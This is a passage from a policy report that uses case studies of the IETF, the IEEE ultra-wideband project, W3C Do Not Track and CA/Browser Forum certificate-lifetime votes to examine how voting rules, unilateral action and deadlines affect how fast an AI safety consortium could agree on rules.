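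The effect also depended on the subject of the work. Simcoe found it most clearly in the two areas nearest to the products people use, applications (such as e-mail and messaging) and transport, at 7.5 and 11.7 days respectively for each point of commercial share. In the area covering the internet's basic addressing, which the IETF had largely settled before the companies arrived, the estimate was 1.6 days and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect grew over time, from roughly nothing for drafts submitted in 1993 and 1994 to 12 days a point for the most recent group. This suggests that a safety consortium should start on a rule before its members have built competing products around it.

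Agreement appears to have taken longer when a draft had at least one author from academia or a non-profit organisation. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider for these drafts. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. Companies can license patents to each other or support each other's proposals in different committees, but a professor who works on a single standard can do neither. This finding is less certain than the one about companies, because the difference shrinks to three months and is no longer statistically significant when he compares documents from the same working group. A consortium may also want outsiders because they won't give up a safeguard in return for a favour elsewhere.

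Groups whose authors' employers held more patents in related fields took slightly longer over standards. The difference from other documents was only about 20 days for a typical increase in patents, and could easily have been chance. Simcoe warns that his measure of patents is noisy, because it counts whole portfolios when only a handful of patents may matter to a given standard.

### Ultra-wideband radio

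Averages of published standards leave out committees that never agree. One such committee was at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society whose committees write the Wi-Fi standards. In December 2002 the IEEE approved project 802.15.3a on ultra-wideband radio, which sends large amounts of data over short distances. The aim was to let home devices exchange video without cables. Under a plan revised in 2004, the group would submit a finished standard in July 2005.

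Two designs were soon competing. Freescale, a chip maker, backed direct sequence, which sends very short pulses. The WiMedia Alliance backed a design that divides the signal among many frequencies. *Ultrawideband task group agrees to disagree* (Mannion, 2006) reported that Intel led the alliance together with several chip start-ups and consumer electronics companies. Freescale's side already had products, and a common standard based on the other design would have made them obsolete. WiMedia's members had no products yet, but several were preparing chips. They dismissed direct sequence as one supplier's proprietary technology.

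A design needed 75% of the votes to become the basis of the standard, so 19 of 75 voters could block it. Participants in the IEEE group voted as individuals, but the chair, Bob Heile, became so concerned about people voting in blocs that he made the votes anonymous. Some members disliked this and asked at a meeting in January 2005 whether they could reverse it (Wineinger, 2005, *Monterey Meeting Minutes*). Heile replied that he would rule such a motion out of order.

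At the same meeting, Freescale's side answered 26 sets of comments from people who had voted against its design on technical grounds. Several voters doubted that the design could avoid frequencies that regulators in Europe and Japan might decide to protect. Freescale's engineer answered that the design complied with every existing rule, since the only rules were American and his company's chip had passed them. Another voter would consider changing sides after a convincing demonstration at the required speed and distance. Freescale's side replied that the selection rules did not require working hardware, although public demonstrations had taken place. Everyone gave reasons, as the ISO/IEC ballot rules also require, but it was hard to tell from them which objections were really about radio and which were about market share.

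The minutes also record a dispute over patents. IEEE rules let a group adopt a patented design if the owner agrees to license it on reasonable terms, but they forbid members from discussing the terms. An engineer who voted for a design could not learn in the meeting what it would cost his employer to use it. These rules keep competitors from fixing prices, but they also prevent patent owners from offering better license terms as a concession during negotiations.

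In January 2006, the IEEE task group gave up after three years and voted to ask the IEEE to withdraw the project. Its minutes record 71 votes for, 4 against and 10 abstentions. The larger working group it belonged to agreed by 72 votes to none. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses conflict moves to the market* described this as probably the task group's only consensus in at least two years.

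When the IEEE's staff asked why the project was being withdrawn, Heile (2006) answered in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* (a PAR is the IEEE's formal authorisation of a project) that the process "was in total deadlock." He wrote that one side would have accepted a joint proposal, but the other, which he did not name, would not and had enough votes to block it. He added that it was probably too early for a standard anyway, because regulation of the technology and demand for it were so uncertain, though this had not influenced the decision. If he was right, the failure did less harm than three years of meetings would suggest, because a standard finished on time might have settled on a design that regulators or customers then rejected.

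The companies went on to sell both designs, and neither camp needed the other's permission to do so. The two camps said in a joint statement, quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006), that it was more prudent to let the market develop several ultra-wideband technologies. Customers risked buying devices that would not work together, and Microwave Journal warned that the lack of a standard could shrink the market the camps were competing for.

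Heile thought the voting rule was part of the problem. He told the IEEE committee that oversees his working group that such collisions were becoming more common, and that the 75% requirement made blocking relatively easy. He also worried about companies putting economic pressure on voters, which was difficult to prove, and about whether acting against it would invite lawsuits. In reply, Sherman (2006), in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, passed on several ideas that people had raised, including a threshold of 66%, one vote per company instead of per engineer, and an automatic split into two projects when a group meets a predefined test for stalemate. A lower threshold would help only if one camp could reach it, while a split would end any deadlock but give up on a single standard.

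### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was in some ways better suited to quick decisions than the IETF. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, first took its core protocols to the IETF. He became frustrated with a process that tried to address every possible technical objection, and in 1994 he founded the W3C as a more centralised body (Simcoe, 2013, *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*). The W3C approves its members, most of which are dues-paying companies. Its standards still require consensus, and a working group's chair judges whether the group has reached it, as at the IETF.

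In September 2011 the W3C started a working group on Do Not Track, a browser signal that lets users ask websites not to follow them around the web. The signal was trivial to send, and some browsers already sent it. The group had to decide what companies must do when they received it.

Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's visits to other firms' sites. Advertising companies, which earned money from that data, were prepared to stop using it to choose which advertisements a person saw, but wanted to keep collecting it for other purposes, such as market research and measuring how well advertisements worked. Browser makers wanted a setting their users could trust, but some, especially Google, also sold advertising.

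Both radio camps would have gained something from a common standard, even if each preferred its own. Many advertising companies, however, were better off with no definition of Do Not Track, because they could ignore the signal until there was one. They could therefore get the outcome they wanted by holding out.

A single firm, Microsoft, then made agreement harder. In May 2012 it announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that a default setting expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's. The default also meant that companies honouring the signal would have lost data about most users of a leading browser, instead of only those who cared enough to change a setting.

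When members could not agree, the chairs collected the objections to each option and chose the one with the weakest objections. This stopped a minority from blocking a text indefinitely, but members who lost could still leave. In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal for the main document, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American trade associations, left the group. The remaining members could still write a definition, but the companies that would have to follow it were the ones the alliance represented.

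The group published the format of the signal in 2015 and a definition of compliance in 2016. Both were candidate recommendations, the stage at which the W3C invites companies to try out a specification, but hardly any advertising companies tried them. In January 2019, after more than seven years, the W3C closed the group and published the documents as notes, which do not carry its endorsement as standards. It explained that too few companies had adopted the signal or planned to.

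By then browser makers had begun to act alone. Apple started to limit tracking in Safari in 2017, and Mozilla began to block many trackers in Firefox by default in 2019. The joint signal worked only if the companies that received it chose to honor it. These measures worked without advertisers' consent, because the browser itself did not store or send the data that trackers needed. They gave some protection, but only to each company's own users, and advertisers could look for ways around them.

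### Failures attract attention

People write more about committees that collapse or run late than about those that finish on time, so a collection of well-known cases makes deadlock look more common than it is. The European standards for AI, for example, have drawn attention because they are late.

The ultra-wideband story could be misleading, because another group in Heile's working group did agree on a standard that used ultra-wideband radio, for devices that send little data. It put a draft to its first ballot in December 2005, a month before the other group gave up. According to the IEEE group's own account, the draft passed by 158 votes to 19 in the working group and 96 to 2 in the wider ballot that followed, and the standard received final approval on 22 March 2007, 15 months after the first ballot. The draft included two optional radio designs, so the group did not have to choose a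 single design.

Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reported that a Wi-Fi group agreed unanimously on a compromise draft in Hawaii, in the same week that the ultra-wideband project ended there. The Wi-Fi group had also split into camps, and members had complained that a consortium led by Intel had held up the draft for two months. The IEEE did not approve the finished standard until 2009.

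Committees can also learn from another committee's failure. In the week of the withdrawal, members of another group discussed what to do if the same thing happened to them. One suggestion in the minutes was to force the remaining proposals to merge and then hold a confirmation vote (IEEE, 2006). If the merged proposal got less than 75%, the group would ask for its own project to end. Under such a rule, a camp that blocked the merger would get no standard, and would find this out within months.

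The IETF data give a better idea of how often committees fail, because Simcoe included every working group with a revised draft, not only the famous ones. About one in ten groups (25 of 249) published nothing. Another 48 published only informational or experimental documents, though some of these groups may never have intended to write a standard. Failure was much more common for individual drafts. About half of the 3,521 original submissions expired, including many that their authors never revised. The average of 774 days covers only the drafts that succeeded. Someone who submits a new draft has a fair chance of working on it for more than a year and then giving up.

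Even this record leaves out projects that never began. The IETF's steering group has to approve each new working group, and some proposals presumably fail there or never get that far because their supporters expect a fight. Other supporters take their proposals elsewhere, as Berners-Lee did. Failures in private consortia are even harder to count because few consortia publish their drafts and e-mails as the IETF does. If several competitors discuss a safety rule for a year and drop it without an announcement, people outside those companies can't count it as a failure.

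## When one company acts before the committee does: web security certificates

Browser makers have much more power over the companies that issue website certificates than over advertisers, whom they could not force to honour the Do Not Track signal. A certificate is useless if browsers reject it. Between 2017 and 2025, a consortium of certificate issuers and browser makers voted five times on how long a certificate may last. It twice rejected a limit of 398 days, and in 2020 Apple imposed that limit alone. The consortium and Apple dealt with the same question, so they are unusually easy to compare.

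### What a certificate does and why it expires

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a file that proves the site's identity and helps set up an encrypted connection (Help Net Security, *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*, 2026). An issuer, also called a certificate authority, checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name and then signs the certificate. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of issuers they trust, and their software accepts a certificate only if it traces back to an issuer on the list.

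Someone who steals the secret key for a bank's certificate, or obtains a certificate for the bank through an issuer's mistake, can pose as the bank. The issuer can revoke a bad certificate, but this often fails to protect people. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), issuers don't revoke every bad certificate in time, and browsers that check each certificate online may get a slow response or none. An expiry date avoids these problems because the browser can read it from the certificate itself.

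If a certificate is equally likely to be stolen on any day of its life and revocation fails, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is about 412 days for an 825-day certificate, 199 for a 398-day certificate and less than 24 for a 47-day certificate. A mistake in checking the applicant can last longer, because issuers may reuse old checks. Under the 2019 rules, an issuer could rely on a check for 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a single error could last four and a half years, as CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) points out. From March 2029, the limits will be 10 days for a domain name check and 47 for the certificate, so an error in that check will last at most 57 days.

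### Who pays for shorter lifetimes

Halving a certificate's lifetime doubles the number of renewals. Website owners do most of this work, and browsers warn visitors away from a site whose owner forgets. Software can renew certificates automatically, but many owners didn't use it. Entrust, an issuer, cited a survey by its competitor DigiCert in which 81% of respondents opposed a cut to 398 days and 70% had no automation (Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*). The 545 responses came only from DigiCert's customers, and those who disliked the change may have been more likely to answer.

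Issuers have to repeat their checks and deal with customers unhappy about the extra work. An issuer whose customers renew by hand has more to lose than one whose customers renew automatically. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues 90-day certificates automatically, had nothing to change.

Long certificate lifetimes create more work for browser makers than short ones. Sleevi (2017), in *Draft Ballot 185*, argued for Google that the lifetime determines how long browsers must keep workarounds for outdated practices, since certificates that depend on them stay in use until they expire. Tracking revoked certificates also takes more work when more of them are unexpired. Browser makers do hardly any of the renewal work. The two sides could therefore agree that shorter lifetimes were safer and still disagree about whether to adopt them.

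### Two classes, each with a veto

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body that writes the common rules for these certificates. Its voting members are either issuers or "certificate consumers", which are mainly browser makers. A proposal needs at least two thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the consumers' votes, not counting abstentions, so either group can block it. But the Forum's rules are a minimum, and a browser maker can demand more from the issuers its browser trusts.

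| Proposal | Maximum lifetime | Issuers (for–against) | Browser makers (for–against) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 185, February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| Ballot 193, March 2017 | 825 days | 24–0 | 5–0 | In force March 2018 |
| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| Apple's own limit, February 2020 | 398 days | No vote | No vote | In force September 2020 |
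| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days | 15–4 | 5–0 | In force September 2020 |
| SC-081v3, April 2025 | 200, then 100, then 47 days | 25–0 | 4–0 | In steps, March 2026 to March 2029 |

At the start of 2017, most certificates could last up to 39 months. Google's ballot would have cut this limit to 398 days, starting on 24 August 2017. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that Let's Encrypt was the only issuer to vote in favour and that browser makers tied, with Apple abstaining. Several opponents accepted the aim but objected to the speed of the change. Purvis (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, wrote that Cisco supported one-year certificates but wanted more time to introduce them. According to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot*, Microsoft agreed with shortening certificate lifetimes but considered the proposed period too short to be workable. Symantec's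 *Ballot 185 (Revised)* (2017) suggested 27 months, starting in February 2018 or later.

The Forum then adopted a proposal very close to Symantec's suggestion. Entrust, which had voted against the first ballot, proposed a limit of 825 days (about 27 months) from 1 March 2018. The proposal passed without opposition three weeks after the first ballot failed (CA/Browser Forum, 2017, in *Ballot 193*). Mozilla abstained because the ballot did not settle whether 825 days was the final limit or a step towards a shorter one (Markham, 2017, in *Voting has started on Ballot 193*).

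Google proposed 398 days again in August 2019, in ballot SC22. It moved the starting date from March to April 2020 after hearing that some customers freeze changes to their computer systems until the end of February. All seven browser-class members that voted were in favour, including Microsoft, which had voted no in 2017. Support among issuers had risen from 4% to 35%, and Comodo, by then renamed Sectigo, was among those that changed sides. But of the 31 issuers that voted for or against, 20 voted no, and 11 were enough to block the ballot. Entrust objected that the browser makers had not provided a comprehensive security analysis.

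### How Apple bound the firms that had voted no

Apple announced its own limit on certificate lifetimes at a Forum meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, five months after SC22 failed. Wilson (2020) confirmed it in writing for Apple on 3 March, in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*. Apple's devices would reject any certificate that started on or after 1 September 2020 and lasted more than 398 days. Entrust warned in *Apple Announces 398-Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, which would make every certificate signed under it useless on Apple's devices.

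A website owner usually wants visitors with every common browser, so the certificate has to satisfy all of them. The limit that matters is therefore the shortest one:

usable lifetime = min(Forum's limit, Apple's limit, Google's limit, ...).

Once Apple accepted only 398 days, the Forum's 825-day limit made little difference. Issuers could still sell two-year certificates, but few customers would buy one that failed on iPhones. Entrust, which had voted against the 398-day limit in both 2017 and 2019, stopped offering two-year certificates on 1 July, two months before the deadline, as it told customers in *Apple Reduces Validity Period for TLS/SSL Certificates to 398 days* (2020). A browser maker could tighten the rule alone but could not loosen it, because the other browsers would still have rejected longer certificates.

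Apple could also enforce the rule easily, because its software reads the start and end dates on each certificate and outsiders can look for violations in public logs. An issuer could escape the new rule by putting a false start date on a certificate, and SC22's supporters said some issuers had done this before. A rule that requires safety tests would be harder to check.

In July 2020 the Forum wrote Apple's limit, along with other requirements that individual browser makers had introduced, into its common rules. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) explains that issuers had to follow several sets of rules at once, and that auditors did not necessarily check all of them. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no ten months earlier, seven now voted yes, four voted no, one abstained and eight did not vote. Those seven may still have opposed the 398-day limit, since the ballot contained many other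 changes and Apple's limit would apply however they voted. In *VOTING BEGINS*, Zacharopoulos (2020) voted yes for the Greek issuer HARICA but called the 398-day limit controversial.

Joint adoption still mattered because it gave the industry one text and one set of audit checks. Soon after the limit took effect, Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that GoDaddy, which had opposed SC22, had issued certificates that were valid for too long. He could now cite a Forum rule as well as Apple's decision.

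### Agreement on 47 days

Apple's decision changed what an issuer could expect from voting no. Suppose an issuer assigns a value of 0 to the old rules, −1 to a shorter limit with long notice, and −2 to a limit that a browser maker imposes at short notice. If the issuer expects a no vote to preserve the old rules, it votes no. If it expects a browser maker to act anyway, a no vote leads to −2 and a yes vote to −1, so it votes yes even though it still prefers the old rules.

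Google had already warned in its 2017 ballot that browser makers would impose the limit themselves if the vote failed. Comodo's representative asked whether Chrome would do so regardless of the outcome, and voted no anyway (Alden, 2017, in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*). Google did not impose the limit in the next three years. After 2020, issuers had an actual example of a browser maker acting alone.

The next proposal came from Apple, this time through the Forum. By 11 December 2024, Wilson was already revising a draft in response to comments (Wilson, 2024, *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*). Formal discussion ran from late January to April 2025, and the ballot passed on 11 April with no votes against and five abstentions among issuers. Sectigo endorsed it. Six issuers that had voted against SC22 voted in favour, and Entrust abstained. The ballot cuts the limit to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March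 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Its supporters phased in the cuts partly so that the Forum could change course if problems appeared.

Apple's decision to act alone is probably only part of the explanation. Support among certificate issuers had been growing before Apple acted, and automatic renewal was becoming easier. One contributor to the 2020 discussion credited Let's Encrypt's 90-day certificates with improving renewal software. Companies that sell automation, such as Sectigo, also gain from frequent renewals.

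Issuers carried out the first step on time. DigiCert began issuing 199-day certificates on 24 February 2026, three weeks before the deadline (DigiCert's *How the 199-day limit affects reissues, duplicates, and renewals*). Stanford University IT told its users that almost all issuers and browser makers were following the new limit (*Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*).

The effect on website owners is less clear. In a survey that Sectigo commissioned in July 2026, 61% of 500 senior IT and security leaders reported a certificate-related outage or incident in the previous year, and only 4% had automated more than 90% of their renewals. Help Net Security notes that most of that year fell under the old limit. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* (2026) cites another vendor's survey, from before the change, that found outages at 72% of organisations. Sectigo's chief compliance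 officer predicted a wave of failures around 1 October, when 200-day certificates issued in mid-March would expire (TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*). Sectigo sells a remedy for such failures, and its July survey came too early to test the forecast.

### How long each path took

The next table shows the time from the first known draft or announcement to the day the limit took effect. The first two rows both start from Google's draft of 31 January 2017.

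| Path | First proposal | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 days, by vote | 31 January 2017 | 1 March 2018 | 13 months |
| 398 days, from Google's first draft | 31 January 2017 | 1 September 2020 | 43 months |
| 398 days, from Apple's announcement | February 2020 | 1 September 2020 | 6 to 7 months |
| 200 days, by vote | By 11 December 2024 | 15 March 2026 | At least 15 months |
| 47 days, by vote | By 11 December 2024 | 15 March 2029 | At least 51 months |

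Apple was much faster, but it relied on the Forum's earlier work. It took its limit from ballots that the Forum had debated twice, and it knew from the vote on SC22 that the other browser makers wanted the same limit. If Apple had been the first to raise the question, it might have needed longer or chosen a different limit.

The Forum's disagreement delayed the 398-day limit by three years if Apple's date is compared with the one in Ballot 185, or by five months if it is compared with the one in SC22. Existing certificates also stayed valid after the limit took effect. One issued for 825 days on 31 August 2020 lasted until December 2022, so users had to wait more than two more years for the full benefit.

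When the Forum's members did agree, most of the time before a change took effect was notice to customers. Ballot 193 passed 45 days after Google's first draft of Ballot 185 and took effect 349 days after it passed. SC-081v3 took at least four months of discussion and voting, followed by 11 months' notice of the first step. Apple gave six months' notice in writing. Some of Apple's speed advantage therefore came from giving website owners less time to prepare, and a committee could also have shortened the notice if its members had been willing.

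### When one firm can break a deadlock

The general argument for letting a single firm go first runs as follows:

1. The leader can bear the cost of acting alone.
2. Other firms need its approval, or fear being left behind if they don't follow.
3. Its rule is sound.
4. The leader can therefore end the deadlock, and the industry will be safer sooner than if everyone waited for a joint decision.

Apple's main risk was that issuers would ignore it. Safari users would then have seen error messages on ordinary websites, and some might have switched to another browser. By 2020 this risk was small, since the other large browser makers had voted for the same limit. It would have been greater in 2017, when they were divided, and this may be one reason Google did not act then. The decision was also easier for Apple because other people did most of the extra work. A firm that has to bear the burden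 of a safeguard itself, for example by delaying its own product, needs a stronger reason to go first.

Apple's decision became a rule for the industry because Apple controlled something others needed. Microsoft had no such control over advertisers, who could ignore its Do Not Track default and still show advertisements to Internet Explorer's users. Both companies were large and acted alone, but only Apple could make ignoring its decision worse for others than following it. Such control also has to be hard to avoid. Apple's limit would have had little effect if websites could have sent iPhone users to another browser without losing them.

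A leader without such control has to rely on firms that follow by choice. Mozilla did not need Apple's approval, but it was ready to adopt the same limit. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied to Apple's notice that she would have preferred a decision by the Forum but that "the ball is already rolling". Mozilla could follow easily because it had already voted for the rule. A rival that opposes a safeguard lacks that reason to follow, but it may do so if customers begin to expect the safeguard. AI developers also sometimes match each other's safety pledges. Farrell and Saloner's mixture of negotiation and lone action also relies on followers that would rather copy the leader than go their own way.

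A firm with Apple's power can impose a bad rule as easily as a good one, so whether the rule is sound is a separate question. There are good reasons to think shorter lifetimes reduce harm, and several opponents in 2017 accepted the aim. But neither SC22 nor SC-081v3 included an estimate of how many attacks a shorter limit would prevent, or a comparison of that benefit with the damage from extra outages. Entrust's complaint about the missing analysis was fair. The unanimous vote in 2025 is only weak evidence of the benefit, because by then issuers had a reason to vote yes even if they doubted it.

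### Objections to private rule-making

Apple's decision overrode the votes of 20 issuers. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice to certificate users from CESNET, which operates the Czech academic network, describes the Forum as primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Formally, Apple decided only what its own devices would trust, and it has a duty to the people who use them. It would be odd if companies that sell certificates could force Apple to accept ones it considers unsafe. But a website can't realistically give up visitors with iPhones, so Apple's right to set rules for its own products gives it power over people who have never bought one. That power would be less troubling if Apple had to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

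A company that acts first may also choose rules that suit itself. Shorter lifetimes make browsers cheaper to maintain and move work to issuers and website owners, so browser makers had a commercial reason to favour them. Issuers had commercial reasons to resist, and the Forum's voting rule let them protect those interests for three years. A rule is less likely to be self-serving if firms with different interests support it. Eleven issuers, including Let's Encrypt and Amazon, had voted for a 398-day limit before Apple acted, which makes it harder to dismiss the limit as a convenience for browser makers.

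Website owners, who would bear the burden of the change, had little say in it. They have no vote in the Forum, though issuers passed on their objections and SC22 moved a date because of them. Alden wrote in 2017 that many of Comodo's customers lacked the staff, skills or software to cope. One reply is that owners had been able to make their case in two earlier rounds of debate. Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, quotes another participant in the 2019 discussion, who took the DigiCert survey as evidence of how badly organisations needed to modernise. That may be true of a large company, but it is less help to a small charity whose website goes down because a volunteer missed a renewal.

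Apple's announcement also left out details that a committee would probably have settled. Apple told the Forum's meeting before it published a written notice, and some people wrongly concluded that existing two-year certificates would stop working. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign complained that Apple's e-mail, support article and root policy did not make clear whether a longer-lasting certificate would only fail on Apple's devices or also count as a breach by the issuer. More than two months later, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, was still asking Apple to publish an answer.

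Separate rules can keep causing problems after they take effect. Google announced that from June 2026 Chrome would no longer support certificates with a particular feature, and HARICA, a certificate issuer, copied the date into its own policy. Google later postponed the change to March 2027. HARICA (2026) reported that it had not updated its policy and had kept issuing certificates with the feature, in breach of its own rules. It had to replace and revoke them within five days. The mistake was HARICA's, but issuers have more dates to track when each browser maker can set and change its own.

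Cisco supported the 398-day limit but abstained on SC31 because the ballot included measures that the Forum had previously rejected. It worried that this precedent would make meaningful collaboration harder (Purvis, 2020, *VOTING BEGINS*). If members expect one company to impose its view after losing a vote, they have less reason to spend months on a compromise. Apple did return to the Forum for the next reduction, accepted months of discussion and agreed to spread the change over several years. But it could have acted alone again, and the issuers knew this when they voted.

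## How voting rules and delegation change the pace

The CA/Browser Forum had a member that could act without it, but few consortia do. A consortium that decides too slowly may therefore have to change its own rules. It can lower the number of votes a proposal needs, admit fewer members, let a smaller group decide some matters, or set a date after which someone else decides. Most of these changes save time by making it harder for one member to hold up the rest.

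### Votes needed to pass

Requiring unanimity can slow a consortium even when its members object only in good faith. Suppose each of the six AI developers has a 15% chance of finding something unacceptable in a draft, independently of the others. Each new draft carries the same risk and takes three months to write and put to a vote. All six will accept a given draft only 38% of the time, so agreement takes about eight months on average. If five votes are enough, the chance rises to 78% and the average time falls to just under four months. Lowering the requirement to four votes saves less than one additional month.

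The difference grows with membership. In a consortium of thirty firms, each with the same 15% chance of objecting, a draft would win unanimous support less than 1% of the time but two-thirds support more than 99% of the time.

*Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013), a study of how standards organisations design their rules, reports that ISO, IEC and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC relaxed their definition of consensus from unanimity to a two-thirds majority. They were under pressure from newer industry consortia, which many observers expected to replace them. The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, and in 1999 it reported that a fifth of its standards had taken less than three years. An average and a share are not directly comparable, and standards bodies also simplified their paperwork in these years, so the figures don't show how much the voting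 rule contributed.

A lower threshold helps less when members object in blocs. A camp with 40% of the votes can block a proposal under a two-thirds rule as well as under the 75% rule that frustrated the ultra-wideband group. Some bodies also explicitly protect large minorities. At OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, two thirds of the members can approve a proposal only if no more than a quarter object, as Farrell and Simcoe note. In a body of thirty, eight members could stop a proposal that the other 22 support.

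### Founders, newcomers and classes of member

A consortium can also save time by starting small. Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft were among the original sponsors of the USB connector, and five companies founded the Bluetooth group. According to Simcoe, the founders of USB, Bluetooth and HDMI agreed on the technical specification and the licensing terms among themselves before releasing anything. They could leave other firms out of these discussions because they were large enough to make the standard succeed, which gave everyone else a reason to adopt it.

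A safety rule doesn't attract outsiders in this way, because a developer that ignores it may not lose any customers. The founders of a safety consortium would need another way to bring in the rest of the industry, perhaps through customers or insurers who ask for the tests.

Simcoe describes an approach in which a small consortium writes the text and then takes it to an open standards body for approval. The founders avoid much of the bargaining at the drafting stage, and outsiders still get a hearing. But if several small consortia do this, they may arrive with incompatible finished texts, and the stalemate moves to the open body. Outsiders may also suspect that the founders want the body's approval without giving up control. When Sun Microsystems asked ISO to certify its Java programming language, Microsoft formally complained, partly because Sun planned to keep control of the trademarks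 and licensing.

Open membership doesn't always produce a very large committee, because many firms that could attend don't. Simcoe cites a study of an Ethernet standard in which only 71 of the 245 firms that made products for it took part in the committee's meetings. Open membership does bring in people who have no design of their own to defend. How much this helps depends on how the consortium counts their votes.

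Suppose the six developers split three against three over the thirty-day testing rule, and a proposal needs two thirds of the vote. If a university, an insurer and a consumer group join the same pool, six of the nine votes are enough, so the three outsiders can end the split by backing one side. If they instead form a separate class and both classes must approve, the split among the developers still blocks the rule, and the outsiders can block it too. The CA/Browser Forum uses separate classes, which keep other members from outvoting those who will bear most of the burden but add another point at which a proposal can fail. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) uses a milder protection, under which no single interest group may make up a majority of the deciding body.

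### Boards, drafting groups and staff

Company delegates usually have to take a text back to their companies for approval. In the earlier example, approval by six firms whose reviews average two weeks took 4.9 weeks. If the consortium had to update its tests four times a year to keep up with new AI models, members would be waiting for one another's legal reviews for almost 20 weeks a year. An independent board that doesn't need the companies' approval for each decision could approve each update at a meeting. The consortium's staff could do the same if the members had approved a mandate at the start.

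Members can limit what they delegate to the staff. They might let the staff replace the questions in a test but not change the pass mark, or give themselves a month to overturn any decision. But if any single member can overturn a decision, each has its veto again. If overturning one takes a third of the members, most updates will go through, and a company with an unusual objection will have to persuade at least one other.

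Delegation can also slow the start of the work. At the IETF and the IEEE, a central board must approve each new working group before anyone begins to draft, though this can prevent two committees from writing rival standards on the same subject.

### Silence counted as assent

A committee that treats silence as agreement doesn't have to wait for the slowest review. If the six developers get four weeks to object, and their reviews average two weeks as before, the average wait falls from 4.9 weeks to 3.5. But there is a 58% chance that at least one developer will still be reading the text when the four weeks end and will be bound by it anyway. A careful company would object to anything it hadn't finished reading, which would bring back the delay. Treating silence as agreement therefore suits small changes that a firm can check in a day or two.

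Counting silence as a "yes" is also different from leaving out those who don't vote. Suppose two developers vote for a proposal, one votes against and three don't reply. Under a rule that requires two thirds of all members, the proposal fails with two votes out of six. If the committee counts only the firms that vote, it passes by two to one, and if silence means yes, it passes by five to one. If one of the silent firms voted against instead, the proposal would fail among those voting, at two to two, but would still pass by four to two if silence means yes. Counting silence as assent makes it much easier to pass a proposal that most members have not looked at.

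### Deadlines

A deadline speeds up bargaining only if the members dislike what happens when it passes. If the project simply lapses, a firm that never wanted the rule gets the outcome it preferred. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that this kind of deadline works well even for compatibility standards, where every firm wants an agreement. The members all know beforehand that if the talks fail, they can start again the next day.

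Farrell and Simcoe therefore study a different kind of deadline, after which a neutral party chooses. That party could be a government agency that will accept the industry's recommendation if it arrives in time, a group of neutral members with the deciding votes, or a large customer that can establish one design by buying it. They assume that the neutral party can't tell which proposal is better, and ask whether it should decide anyway.

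### What a faster rule costs in quality

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, delay helps select the better of two firms' proposals. Each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. If the firms adopt a proposal of quality q, the winner gets Wq and the loser gets Lq. A firm with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. An earlier paper on the same trade-off between speed and quality, *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996), found that this way of choosing can be excessively slow.

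The delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest,

v = (W − L)/L,

which measures how much more the winner gets than the loser. When v is close to zero, the firms find the better proposal almost immediately. When v is large, they wait for years to learn which of two proposals is slightly better.

A neutral party that can't judge quality can still improve on this. It lets the firms hold out for a while and then, if neither has given in, picks one proposal at random. The weakest proposals have dropped out by then. For many common distributions of quality, there is a single best moment to step in. It comes when the firm about to concede has a proposal of quality q for which

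G(q) = (1 + v)q,

where G(q) is the average quality of all proposals that are at least as good as q. Before that moment, more waiting improves the expected choice by enough to justify the delay. After it, the improvement is too slow.

This example assumes that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A firm with quality q then concedes after −(v/r) ln(1 − q²) years, where r is the discount rate (10% a year in the table). The neutral party should step in when q reaches 1/(1 + 2v). The last three columns give the average quality of the adopted proposal, reduced for the time the firms waited. Choosing the better proposal on the first day would give 0.67.

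| Loser's payoff for every 10 the winner gets | Average delay if nobody steps in | Best time to step in | Score if nobody steps in | Score for an immediate random choice | Score with the best timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 months | 18 months | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 14 months | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 20 years | 3 months | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If losing is nearly as good as winning, the neutral party adds almost nothing. In the middle row, the neutral party has to decide in 44% of cases and picks the worse proposal in half of those. The firms are still better off, because the average delay falls from 2.3 years to less than nine months. In the last row, even a random choice on the first day scores almost twice as high as leaving the firms to settle the dispute themselves.

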